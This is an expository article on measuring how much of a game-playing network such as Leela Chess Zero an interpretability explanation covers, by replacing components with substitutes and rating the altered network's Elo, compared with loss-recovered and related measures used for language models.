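# Measuring how much of a game-playing network an explanation covers by the Elo it retains

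## Game-playing networks, Elo ratings and explanations that can be run

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A strong chess network consists of close to two hundred million numbers, all set by training rather than chosen by a person. Researchers propose explanations of what parts of the network do, such as that one part detects pinned pieces and another adds up the dangers around a king. These explanations are easy to propose but hard to grade. One way to grade an explanation is to turn it into a small working program, replace the explained part with that program, and see how well the altered network still works. If the network plays a game, a natural measure is its Elo rating, which is calculated from its results against other players on the same scale that chess federations use for people.

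### From a board to a move

The networks in question descend from AlphaZero, a program that the company DeepMind built to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from nothing but the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write its network as one function:

(p, v) = f(s)

The network takes a position s and outputs a policy and a value. The *policy* p gives a probability to each move. The *value* v is a single number that estimates the game's outcome on a scale where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. Chess players count the same results as 0, 0.5 and 1, and on their scale the value becomes (v + 1)/2, the expected score. The chess scale is more convenient for working with ratings.

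Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine based on the AlphaZero design. It makes a good running example because anyone can download its networks and inspect them. Its value output gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, which can be combined into an expected score. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game between Leela and Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. Leela was in trouble, and only one move, king to g7, held the draw. The largest network that Monroe and Chalmers trained gave this move a probability of 92.8%. It evaluated the position as 2.2% win, 76.3% draw and 21.5% loss, which gives an expected score of 0.022 + 0.763/2, or about 0.40. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as an easy win for its own side, but the game ended in a draw.

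The newer Leela networks are transformers, the same broad family as language models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each of the 64 squares has its own vector of numbers, and the vectors pass through 15 layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between squares, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each square separately and consists of many simple units called neurons. Two output heads follow the last layer. The value head averages over the squares and computes the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The policy head scores every pairing of a starting square with a destination square, a 64-by-64 grid that covers all moves except pawn promotions, for which it has a small addition. Here, a *component* means any part of the network that a person could take out and replace, from a single neuron to a whole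 head.

A program can choose its move directly from these outputs. It can play the move with the highest policy, or it can use the network to evaluate the position after each legal move and play the move with the best result. Leela Chess Zero has a built-in mode for each method. Both are *searchless play*, although the value method looks one move ahead and needs about twenty network evaluations instead of one.

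The full engine does a good deal more. It runs a *search*, and Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out the routine. The engine keeps a tree of positions with the current one at the root. Each round starts at the root and walks down, at every position taking the move with the highest sum Q + U, until it arrives at a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it once. The value then travels back up the path and enters Q, the running average for each move along the way, while the policy supplies a prior probability P for each of the new position's moves. U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

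U = c × P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

The constant c sets how much weight exploration gets. When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

An example with invented numbers shows how the policy and value outputs together guide the search. Suppose c is 2 and the position has 100 visits. A move with a policy of 30% and 60 visits so far has a bonus of about 0.10, while a move with a policy of 1% and no visits has a bonus of 0.20. The search therefore eventually tries the move that the policy rated very unlikely. If the positions after that move turn out to have high values, its Q rises and it gets more visits. The policy thus guides the search early on, but the values it collects determine the result.

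AlphaZero's training uses the same search. The program plays itself, and after each game training nudges v towards the actual result and p towards the share of visits that the search gave each move. Silver and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights, where z is the result and π is the search's distribution over moves. So the policy is, roughly, a fast guess at what a search would have chosen. This made AlphaZero very selective. It searched 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and in a 100-game match against Stockfish it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

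### Elo ratings, with and without search

The Elo system turns results into ratings and ratings back into predictions. If D is one player's rating minus the other's, the first player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a draw counting as half a point.

| Rating difference D | Expected score, stronger player | Expected score, weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
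| 100 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. A rating is valid only within the pool of players whose games produced it.

The formula can also be inverted to convert a match score into a rating difference. If S is the fraction of the available points a player scored, the difference is 400 × log₁₀(S/(1 − S)). Monroe and colleagues compared two versions of the Leela engine that used the same search but different networks. One had an older convolutional network (a design borrowed from image recognition), and the other had their new transformer. At the fastest of three time limits, the transformer version won 846 games, lost 223 and drew 931. It scored 1311.5 points out of 2000, so S = 0.656 and the formula gives 112 Elo, the figure they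 report. This match is a coarse instance of the procedure for testing explanations, which is to replace one part, keep the rest fixed, play a match and convert the score to Elo. Here the replaced part was a whole network.

With its search running, Leela is much stronger than any human, so the project arranges handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a version starting without one of its rooks won 39 blitz games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. More thinking time helps the humans a lot. At classical time limits, the same program with the same handicap won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against a much weaker field with an average rating of 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a later blitz challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters and nine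 international masters tried it, and one of them, Jeffery Xiong, won more games than he lost.

The results are different without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament among programs, with 400 games per pair, and entered Leela and AlphaZero three times each.

| How the program picks its move | Leela | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
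| Highest policy | 2292 | 1777 |
| Best value one move ahead | 2418 | 1992 |
| Search with 400 simulations | 2858 | 2470 |

The search in the last row is light, a fraction of what the engine does in a serious game, but it adds 566 Elo points to Leela's policy. By the formula, the policy player would score fewer than 4 points in 100 games against the same network with search. Newer networks have slightly higher ratings without search. Monroe and colleagues measured 2374 for policy play and 2466 for value play, in a tournament that they tied to the same scale.

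Leela is still strong without search, though much weaker than with it. These ratings come from a pool of programs, so they can't be read as human ratings. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, which also plays without search, was rated 2299 in that tournament and 2895 in blitz against people on Lichess. Leela's policy was level with it in the tournament. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats searchless Leela as a player of grandmaster class. Humans also reach that level, and only the network with search is clearly superhuman. Anyone who reports a rating for an altered network has to say whether it played with search.

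### Describing a component and replacing it

Much of what researchers report about the inside of game-playing networks is descriptive. They usually use a *probe*, a simple formula, most often linear, fitted to predict a human concept from a layer's activations, which are the numbers the layer produces for a given position. If the formula predicts well on new positions, researchers can read the concept from that layer.

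In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, fitted probes for a broad range of human chess concepts at every block of the network and at many points during training. Chess was convenient because engine programmers had already written such concepts as code, from the presence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to mobility and a full evaluation of the position. Many concepts were easier to predict from the inner layers than from the raw board, which is good evidence that the network computes something close to them. They also predicted the network's value from a set of concepts. Material (the count of pieces) had most of the weight in this prediction early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only late.

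This is real knowledge about AlphaZero, which learned without human games to copy. But as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, a probe measures correlation between a concept and the activations, not causation. Suppose a probe recovers king safety from the tenth layer almost perfectly. The later layers may not use it, or they may use it along with a dozen other quantities in the same layer that no one has named. The probe cannot distinguish these cases, because fitting it leaves the network unchanged, including its moves and its rating.

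Probe results also can't be added into a total for the layer, however many probes one fits. An accuracy of 90% on king safety and one of 70% on mobility have no common unit, and neither shows how much of the layer's work remains unexplained.

A *substitute* takes the same inputs as the component it replaces and returns an output of the same form, which the rest of the network then uses. Whatever the explanation leaves out is missing from the computation. If the missing part mattered, some later layer receives the wrong numbers, the policy or the value shifts, and the program plays a worse move in some positions. If it plays enough worse moves, it loses games. The altered network is still a complete player, so it can be given an Elo rating, and that single rating reflects every consequence of the replacement, including those that nobody thought to check.

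Turning a description of a network into a substitute for part of it can take little extra work. For example, the second analysis by McGrath and colleagues gives a formula that estimates the network's value output from human concepts. They used it to track how the weights on the concepts change during training. Because code for the concepts exists, the formula could also replace the value head in the search, and game results would then show how good a substitute it is.

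The step is demanding because a program has to return an output in every position that comes up, including the strange ones, while a person describing a component may stop at the clear cases.

### Where substitutes come from

Individual neurons make poor building blocks for an explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual remedy is to train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the first. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls such networks *interpretable replacement networks*.

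A **sparse autoencoder** rebuilds a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small language model trained on records of chess games has features for a knight on f3 and for moves that answer a check by creating a pin.

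A **transcoder** also works with a few active features at a time, but it approximates an MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains it on the squared error between its output and the MLP's, plus a penalty that keeps most features off. Lin and colleagues trained transcoders for Leela's MLPs and a matching kind of module for its attention, and they call both *sparse replacement layers*.

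A **decision tree** is a short chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits trees four questions deep to the neurons of a network trained on the disc-flipping game Othello. One neuron follows roughly this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

These differ in how much of the original they replace. With a sparse autoencoder, the original layer still runs, but the next layer receives only a simplified copy of its output. A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation, but its features come from learned weights that a person still has to interpret. The tree is the closest to an explanation in words, since a person can read it aloud and apply it by hand. A more readable replacement can also be less faithful. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin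 and Piotrowski, 2026) found that, in language models, transcoders were better at recovering fine-grained concepts, while the original MLP with most of its neurons pruned was the more faithful replacement.

Suppose someone replaces a good part of Leela's network with substitutes fitted to it, and keeps the search settings and opponents the same. How strong is the resulting player?

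## Loss recovered and why it can overstate an explanation

Most research on how much an explanation covers has been on language models. These models don't play against opponents, so researchers measure how much a substitute for a component increases prediction loss, and they usually convert the increase into a percentage called *loss recovered*. Scores above 90% are common, but they don't imply that the explanation covers nine tenths of what the component does.

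### How the score works

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually comes next, the loss for that token is −ln p. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token, and a loss of 3 nats to about 5%. No model reaches zero loss, because text can't be fully predicted.

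To score a substitute, a researcher measures the loss under three conditions and combines the results:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_sub − L_full)/(L_ablated − L_full)

L_full is the loss of the intact model, and L_sub is the loss with the substitute in place. L_ablated is the loss after *ablation*, or overwriting the component's output with zeros or with its average. The numerator is the increase in loss from the substitute, and the denominator is the increase from ablation. A perfect substitute scores 1, one no better than ablation scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

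*ProtSAE* (2025), which trains sparse autoencoders on models of protein sequences, gives the formula in this form, with zeros as the ablation. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses (L_sub − L_ablated)/(L_full − L_ablated), which is the same formula rearranged. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports the zero-ablation version as its measure of language-modelling behaviour.

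Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2, the substituted one 3 and the ablated one 13. Then

loss recovered = 1 − (3 − 2)/(13 − 2) = 1 − 1/11 ≈ 0.91

So the substitute scores 91%, even though the altered model typically gives the right token only 37% of the probability that the intact model gave it. That drop corresponds to a one-nat increase in loss, and language models whose losses differ by one nat are very different in quality.

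These numbers are invented, but real ones can be similar. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) examines a language model that predicts cell types from biological data. Replacing all its MLPs with transcoders raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67. The transcoders therefore recovered 79% of the loss, but they cut the typical probability of the right token by a factor of more than eight.

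### What counts as zero

The large number in these calculations is L_ablated, which can be higher than the loss from uniform guessing. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,277, or 10.8 nats. An ablated model at 13 nats does worse because training fitted its later layers to inputs of a certain form. A vector of zeros doesn't have that form, so the layers turn it into high probabilities for wrong tokens.

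The effect is worst in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Setting it to zero halfway through the network deletes everything the earlier layers computed, including which words were in the text, so almost any substitute does better.

Researchers can use other reference points, and the choice heavily affects the score. The examples below score the same substitute against four of them, with a loss of 2 for the intact network and 3 with the substitute in place. The last two reference losses are invented but plausible.

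| What counts as zero | Its loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream set to zero | 13 | 91% |
| Equal probability for every token | 10.8 | 89% |
| Each token's overall frequency | 7 | 80% |
| A weak but working language model | 4 | 50% |

Many researchers prefer to replace the component's output with its average, which disrupts the network less than zeros would. They then have to choose which texts to average over.

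The arbitrary zero also makes scores hard to compare between components. Removing a single attention layer often raises a deep network's loss only slightly, because the residual stream carries the rest of the information past it. The denominator is then small, so even a substitute that adds very little loss can get a mediocre score. A score of 90% on the residual stream may therefore mean far more damage than 90% on one attention layer. Readers need the raw losses to see the difference, and papers don't always report them.

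A simple predictor that people fully understand is a more informative reference than zero ablation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used one in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* to test whether written explanations could run part of the language model GPT-2. They described each autoencoder feature as a set of short token patterns, estimated from the patterns alone how active each feature should be, and ran the rest of the network on those estimates. In the best case, the result beat a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. The explanations therefore contained more than a table of token pairs, though they still lost most of what the autoencoder had preserved. The same result would look much more impressive if it were compared with zero ablation.

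### The last tenths of a nat

Loss recovered also counts every nat the same, and a better reference point doesn't fix that. A new model's loss starts near 10.8 nats and falls quickly, because at first the model only has to learn which tokens are common and which tend to follow which. Progress then slows, so getting from 5.0 to 4.5 takes little computation, while getting from 2.0 to 1.5 can take many times as much. Much of what people value in a strong model comes with those late, small improvements. A substitute that keeps the early improvements but loses the late ones still gets a high score.

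As an extreme case, suppose the smallest GPT-2 stands in for the whole of GPT-4, OpenAI's far larger model from 2023. GPT-2's loss on web text is around 3.3 nats. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable figure for GPT-4, but assume it is 2. With the zero at 13 nats, GPT-2 recovers 88% of GPT-4's loss, even though it has only a small fraction of GPT-4's abilities and nobody would call it an explanation of how GPT-4 works. A high score is therefore poor evidence of insight into a model, because a much weaker model can get one without providing any.

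A partial explanation benefits in the same way. If a substitute reproduces only the most common tenth of a layer's features, the loss may rise by just a fraction of a nat, because each missing feature matters in only a few places.

### Counting in training compute

The proposed fix is to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model as good as the altered one. That amount, as a fraction of the compute used to train the intact model, is the altered model's *effective compute*.

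To a good approximation, the loss of well-designed language models falls with training compute C as

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants fitted to a series of models. Solving for C and dividing gives the share that a substitute leaves:

C_sub/C_full = ((L_full − E)/(L_sub − E))^(1/α)

With the earlier losses of 2 and 3, and with E = 1.5 and α = 0.15 as plausible constants, the share of compute is (0.5/1.5)^6.67, or about 0.0007. The substitute recovered 91% of the loss, but someone could train a model to the same loss with less than a thousandth of the original compute.

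Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied the measure to GPT-4. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on the residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network, and ran the model on the autoencoder's reconstructions. The resulting loss was about what a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would reach. A footnote gives the same autoencoder's zero-ablation score as 98.2%.

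They first released this result in June 2024, and very few newer figures have been published since. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) reported theirs that April in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and knew of no other method with a published figure besides the GPT-4 autoencoder.

Their own experiments use a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 simple active pieces and trained a second network to estimate which pieces matter for a given input, on average about 205 per token. Then they ran the model with various pieces switched off. The loss and compute columns below are theirs. The loss-recovered column is calculated from their losses, with zero set at the loss from giving every token equal probability.

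| What runs | Loss | Loss recovered | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces turned down by random amounts | 2.84 | 98.4% | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8% |

Loss recovered varies by less than four percentage points across the table, while compute recovered falls from 100% to 8%. The last 0.13-nat reduction in this model's loss took 73% of its training.

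Bushnaq and colleagues looked up the point in the model's own training run at which it had the same loss as the substitute, instead of fitting a scaling formula. This takes little compute, but it probably makes the substitute look somewhat better than it is. A run interrupted at 8% is usually worse than one planned to end there, because training typically lowers the step size towards the end, which brings a late improvement.

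They also warn against comparing the percentages of different models too closely. If a small model trains for very long, its loss curve is nearly flat at the end, so a tiny rise in loss is equivalent to losing a large share of the training compute. Allowing for that, 8% to 27% for pieces spread over a whole network compares well with 10% for a single point in GPT-4.

Substituting at more than one layer usually raises the loss much further. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted autoencoders into Llama-3.1-8B. The loss was 2.60 with one autoencoder, 3.55 with three, and almost 10 with five, which is worse than predicting from token frequencies alone. Seven autoencoders at a different set of layers gave 7.83, so the choice of layers matters as well as the number. An explanation of a whole network has to cover all the layers at once, so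 good scores for each layer separately give little assurance about it.

### In defence of loss recovered

Effective compute requires a scaling curve, which means training or already having a series of smaller models, and the result is sensitive to how the curve is fitted. In the worked example, changing α from 0.15 to 0.2 raises the answer from 0.07% to 0.4%, and lowering E from 1.5 to 1.0 instead raises it to 1%. The figure is therefore accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Needing smaller models is less of an obstacle than it seems, since they take little compute to train compared with the large one and many model families already include them. A saved training curve also works, if the developer has kept it.

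Loss recovered is also adequate for comparing two autoencoders that replace the same activations in the same model. L_full and L_ablated are the same for both, so the one with the lower L_sub gets the higher score, whichever baseline defines zero. Much of the literature uses loss recovered this way, to show that a new design beats an old one, but such a ranking does not show how much either autoencoder explains. Even for rankings, *SAEBench* treats the trade-off between fidelity and the number of active features as a necessary but insufficient test, because small gains there may not make the features more useful.

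A further reply is that an explanation can be useful even if the model performs worse when run on it. Someone who wants to detect or suppress one behaviour needs a few reliable features, and may not care how the model performs when all its information has to pass through the autoencoder. The model may also still perform fairly well. Chen and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU. It scored 70.0% intact and 64.2% with an autoencoder inserted, still well above the 49.3% scored by the intact 2-billion-parameter model of the same family. This is a good defence of autoencoders as tools, but it doesn't support the claim that a high percentage of loss recovered means a nearly complete explanation.

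Part of the loss may also come from a poor fit between the substitute and the layers after it. Chen and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed and lightly retrained the model around it on 15 million tokens. In their tests on the Gemma models, this closed between 30% and 55% of the gap in loss. Retraining only the layer directly after the autoencoder gave 88% of the benefit of retraining all the later layers. The later layers may have had most of the information they needed and only had to adjust to its new form, or the retrained weights may have learned to supply what the autoencoder had left out. A lower loss doesn't distinguish these possibilities, so any measurement of how much the explanation covers should also include the score from before the retraining.

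### Explained variance and KL divergence

Two other measures avoid the ablated model entirely. *Explained variance* looks only at the activations being replaced:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²)/(mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is the true vector of activations, x̂ is the substitute's version and x̄ is the average vector. A substitute that always returns the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. Because the measure doesn't require running the rest of the network, it takes little compute, but it also gives equal weight to errors that don't affect the network's predictions and errors that ruin them.

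Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a pruned MLP preserved a model's predictions better than transcoders did. In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned MLP needed one learned linear map to do this, and it still left much more of the variance unexplained. Adding more learned terms explained more of the variance but did not bring the predictions closer to the original model's. So part of what the transcoders reproduced made no difference to the model's behaviour.

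The reverse happens too. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) confirmed an earlier finding that replacing the true activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction harms the predictions much more than replacing them with a random point at the same distance. Two substitutes with equal explained variance can therefore harm the predictions by very different amounts.

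Lee and Heimersheim explain much of this result by noting that a random direction in a space of many hundreds of dimensions mostly points where real activations seldom vary, and the network is less sensitive there. For a fairer comparison, they perturbed activations along the difference between two other activations. These perturbations did nearly as much harm as the autoencoder's errors, though the match varied from layer to layer. The autoencoder's errors are probably no worse than other errors in directions that the network uses. This is still a problem for anyone grading a substitute, because a substitute tends to err in these directions.

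Explained variance can also be high when the features are wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. They trained four types of autoencoder on the data, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent.

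In a second test, on the activations of a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues forced an autoencoder's feature directions to stay close to their random starting values. The autoencoder still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the same design trained normally. This suggests that a substitute can come close to a good score without learning much about which directions the network uses.

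*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the predictions themselves. If the intact model gives token i the probability p_i and the altered model gives it q_i, then for one prediction

KL = Σ p_i × ln(p_i/q_i)

and the reported figure is usually an average over many tokens. It is zero only if the two models agree completely. This catches changes that the loss overlooks. Suppose the intact model gives three candidate tokens 50%, 40% and 10%, the altered model gives them 50%, 10% and 40%, and the first token is the right one. Both models have a loss of 0.69 nats, so loss recovered is a perfect 100%. The KL divergence is 0.42 nats, because the altered model has swapped the other two.

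KL divergence has no natural scale. A value of 0.4 shows that the predictions changed, but not whether the model got slightly worse, disastrously worse, or even better. The same value can also mean different things in different models. A small part of a very large network may be enough to predict ordinary tokens fairly well, so destroying most of that network could raise the average divergence only modestly, while destroying the same share of a small network would raise it noticeably.

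The figure also depends on how hard the tester searches for failures. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to choose which supposedly unimportant pieces of their small model to turn down to do the most damage. The divergence from the intact model was 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and 25 nats after 160.

### What a game adds

Loss, variance and divergence are all indirect measures of how well the altered model does its job. People have no agreed way to measure this directly for text in general. An exam such as MMLU comes closer, but it covers a fixed set of questions and its scores can't exceed 100%.

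Researchers grade substitutes for chess networks by the methods of this section. Monroe and colleagues, for example, report a reconstruction error of 1.6% for a transcoder. But because the rules of chess determine who won, an altered network can also get an Elo rating by playing games, which requires no ablated network or scaling curve. A weak reference player is needed only to express the remaining strength as a percentage. Elo also doesn't shrink late gains as loss recovered does. When a player falls 100 points behind a former equal, its expected score against that opponent drops by the same amount whether it is a beginner or the strongest program.

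## Replacing a component and measuring the Elo that remains

The *retained Elo* of an explanation is a network's rating after substitutes built from that explanation replace the components it explains. No one appears to have published such a rating for a superhuman network, so there is no standard protocol. The procedure below combines chess researchers' methods for rating ordinary networks with language-model researchers' methods for testing substitutes. Numbers without a named source are illustrative.

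### The procedure

1. Choose a component, such as one MLP, the value head, or every MLP in the network.
2. Write or train a substitute for it, based on the explanation.
3. Run the network on the substitute's output alone, with no correction.
4. Play the altered network against the intact one and against reference players, with the same search settings throughout.
5. Convert the results into ratings on one scale.

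The ban on corrections matters because they are common in research on language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a *replacement model*, in which transcoders replace all the MLPs of a language model. For each prompt they study, they also add back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version, and they reuse the intact model's attention patterns. The corrected model then gives exactly the same outputs as the intact one. This suits tracing how features interact on that prompt, but a match played with such corrections would not measure the quality of the substitute. If y is the true output and ŷ the substitute's, the network receives ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y, whatever ŷ is, so even a substitute that always returned zeros would retain every Elo point. Attention patterns copied from the intact network would also give the altered network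 information it hadn't computed, so it has to compute its own.

Partial corrections can still help diagnose an explanation's errors. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits an autoencoder's error into a part that a linear formula can predict from the original activations and a remainder. Adding back one part at a time showed that each contributed to the extra loss roughly in proportion to its size. Matches played with the same partial corrections could show which errors lower Elo the most, but only a match without corrections measures the explanation itself.

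A match needs variety, since two programs that always choose the same move in the same position would keep repeating one game. Ruoss and colleagues started their games from the openings in a standard chess encyclopaedia. Monroe and colleagues drew theirs from 2.6 million human openings that favour one side, and played them in pairs. The alternative is to add randomness to the choice of moves, but this can change the rating substantially. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) measured a searchless Leela network at 2268 when it always played its top move and at 1367 when it drew moves at random according to their probabilities.

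If the substitute does serious damage, the altered network loses almost every game against the intact one, so a direct match gives little information about the Elo difference. Players of intermediate strength can link the two, and a program such as BayesElo then fits all the ratings jointly to the results. More precise ratings require more games. A useful check is to insert an exact copy of the component through the same code and confirm that the rating stays the same.

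### What makes a substitute explanation-derived

A replacement can retain a high Elo without being an explanation. Monroe and colleagues trained their 191-million-parameter transformer on games that an earlier Leela network, with about 100 million parameters, had played with search. The new network was stronger than the old one. If it replaced the whole old network, it would retain more than 100% of the Elo, but it wouldn't explain the old network, because nobody can read the new one either.

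A substitute is explanation-derived if it implements a statement about what the component computes and does nothing else. A person must be able to write that statement down before the match and dispute it piece by piece. Training can help produce the statement. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, an algorithm chose the tests in each decision tree, and the finished tree is the statement. A small neural network trained to predict the same neuron equally well would not qualify.

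Transcoders are a harder case because people label their features only after training, so a match played with transcoders in place tests the features but not the labels. Lin and colleagues checked some of their labels for Leela against rules written as code. One attention feature was active only on squares of the same colour as the player's own king, as its label said, but it was active on just 8.6% of those squares. That is fewer than three squares on average, out of the 32 that the rule picks out in every position. A substitute that followed the label would therefore switch this feature on about 12 times too often. Testing the labels requires running the network on them, as Gao and colleagues did when they ran GPT-2 on written explanations of its features.

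A chess program can be readable without explaining a network. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2026) adapted machine-learned patterns into tactics that a person can read, the best of which suggest moves at about the level of a human beginner. They propose to evaluate the tactics by adding them to an existing engine. The resulting rating would show whether the tactics are good chess, but the tactics don't describe the inside of any network.

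*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) uses Elo as evidence that a language model's explanations of its moves are accurate. Its model gained 915 points over seven rounds of training and reached 2697. But the paper did not replace any part of the model with an explanation, so the rating measures the computation that picked the moves, which may have little to do with the explanations.

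### A rating or a share

Suppose the intact network has a rating of 3600, and the network with substitutes has 3100. The retained Elo is then 3100, and the explanation has lost 500 points. By the Elo formula, the altered network's expected score against the intact one is

1/(1 + 10^(500/400)) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 points in 100 games.

It is tempting to divide 3100 by 3600 and report 86%, but only differences between Elo ratings have a meaning. A meaningful percentage needs a second fixed point, the *floor*, which is a weak reference player that counts as zero:

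retained share = (E_sub − E_floor)/(E_full − E_floor)

Here E_sub is the rating with the substitutes in place, and E_full is the rating of the intact network. A constant added to all three ratings cancels out, but the choice of floor affects the result, as the table shows for the same pair of networks.

| Floor | Floor's rating | Retained share | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 400 | 84% | All skill beyond the rules of the game |
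| Same network, component ablated | 2000 | 69% | The component's own contribution |
| Smaller network, same search | 2600 | 50% | The large network's advantage over a small one |
| Best human | 2850 | 33% | The superhuman margin |

A random player is easy to program and won't change over time. But most of the distance between random moves and 3600 consists of skills that ordinary players have, such as not leaving pieces where the opponent can take them for nothing, so a substitute that kept only those skills would get a high share. Similarly, *Dmitry's koan* reports that statistics on sequences of three or four tokens explain almost all of the loss of an 80-billion-parameter language model when a randomly initialised network is the zero. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq objects that loss recovered gives readers a wrong sense of scale, and the same objection could be made to an Elo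 share measured from random play. The random player is also hard to rate. Against a player rated 3200 points higher, it would score one point in 100 million games, so its rating has to be estimated through a long chain of intermediate players.

The ablated network's rating sets the zero of the scale, as its loss does in loss recovered. Sandmann and colleagues did not test substitutes, but they rated Leela's policy with the outputs of all layers after a chosen one set to zero. The rating was 351 with every layer zeroed and 1082 with the last four of the 15 layers zeroed, compared with 2268 for the intact network. On a scale from 351 to 2268, the network with four layers zeroed retains 38%, but by the Elo formula it would score only about one point in 1,000 games against the intact network. The zero point also depends on which component is ablated. A substitute that recovers half of a 1,600-point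 contribution and one that recovers half of a 40-point contribution both get 50%, so these percentages are comparable only between substitutes for the same component.

Using a smaller network as the floor comes closest to measuring effective compute. Ruoss and colleagues trained searchless networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters on the same data, and their tournament rated them 2025, 2259 and 2299. If substitutes lowered the largest network's rating to 2025, it would play only as well as a network one thirtieth its size. Even a loss of 40 points would put it level with a network half its size, although the uncertainty of about 16 points on each rating makes that comparison rough. A series of smaller networks, or of checkpoints from training, is better than a single one because it lets us convert any retained Elo into an equivalent size or amount of training.

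The best human's rating is the natural floor for measuring how much of a network's superhuman strength an explanation covers. But this floor is an estimate, because human and engine ratings come from different pools and few games on equal terms connect them. The intact network must also play clearly above the floor, which rules out testing it without search.

Researchers can avoid most arguments about the floor by publishing the three ratings along with the share. The rest of this section mostly uses the loss in points, E_full − E_sub, which doesn't depend on the floor.

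### Policy, value and search

A bad substitute lowers Elo only if the program uses its output. A program that plays the move with the highest policy doesn't use the value head, so it retains all its Elo even if the substitute for that head returns random numbers. Likewise, replacing the policy head has no effect in value play. Most components are in the body that both heads share, and a substitute there affects both outputs. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) located all the mechanisms it reports in the body.

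Value play is also a harder test for substitutes because the program evaluates the position after every legal move, including blunders, and few of those positions would come up in a sensible game. Lin and colleagues trained their sparse replacement layers on positions from Lichess games, so a value player using those layers would often have to evaluate positions unlike the training data. With search, the program evaluates many more such positions.

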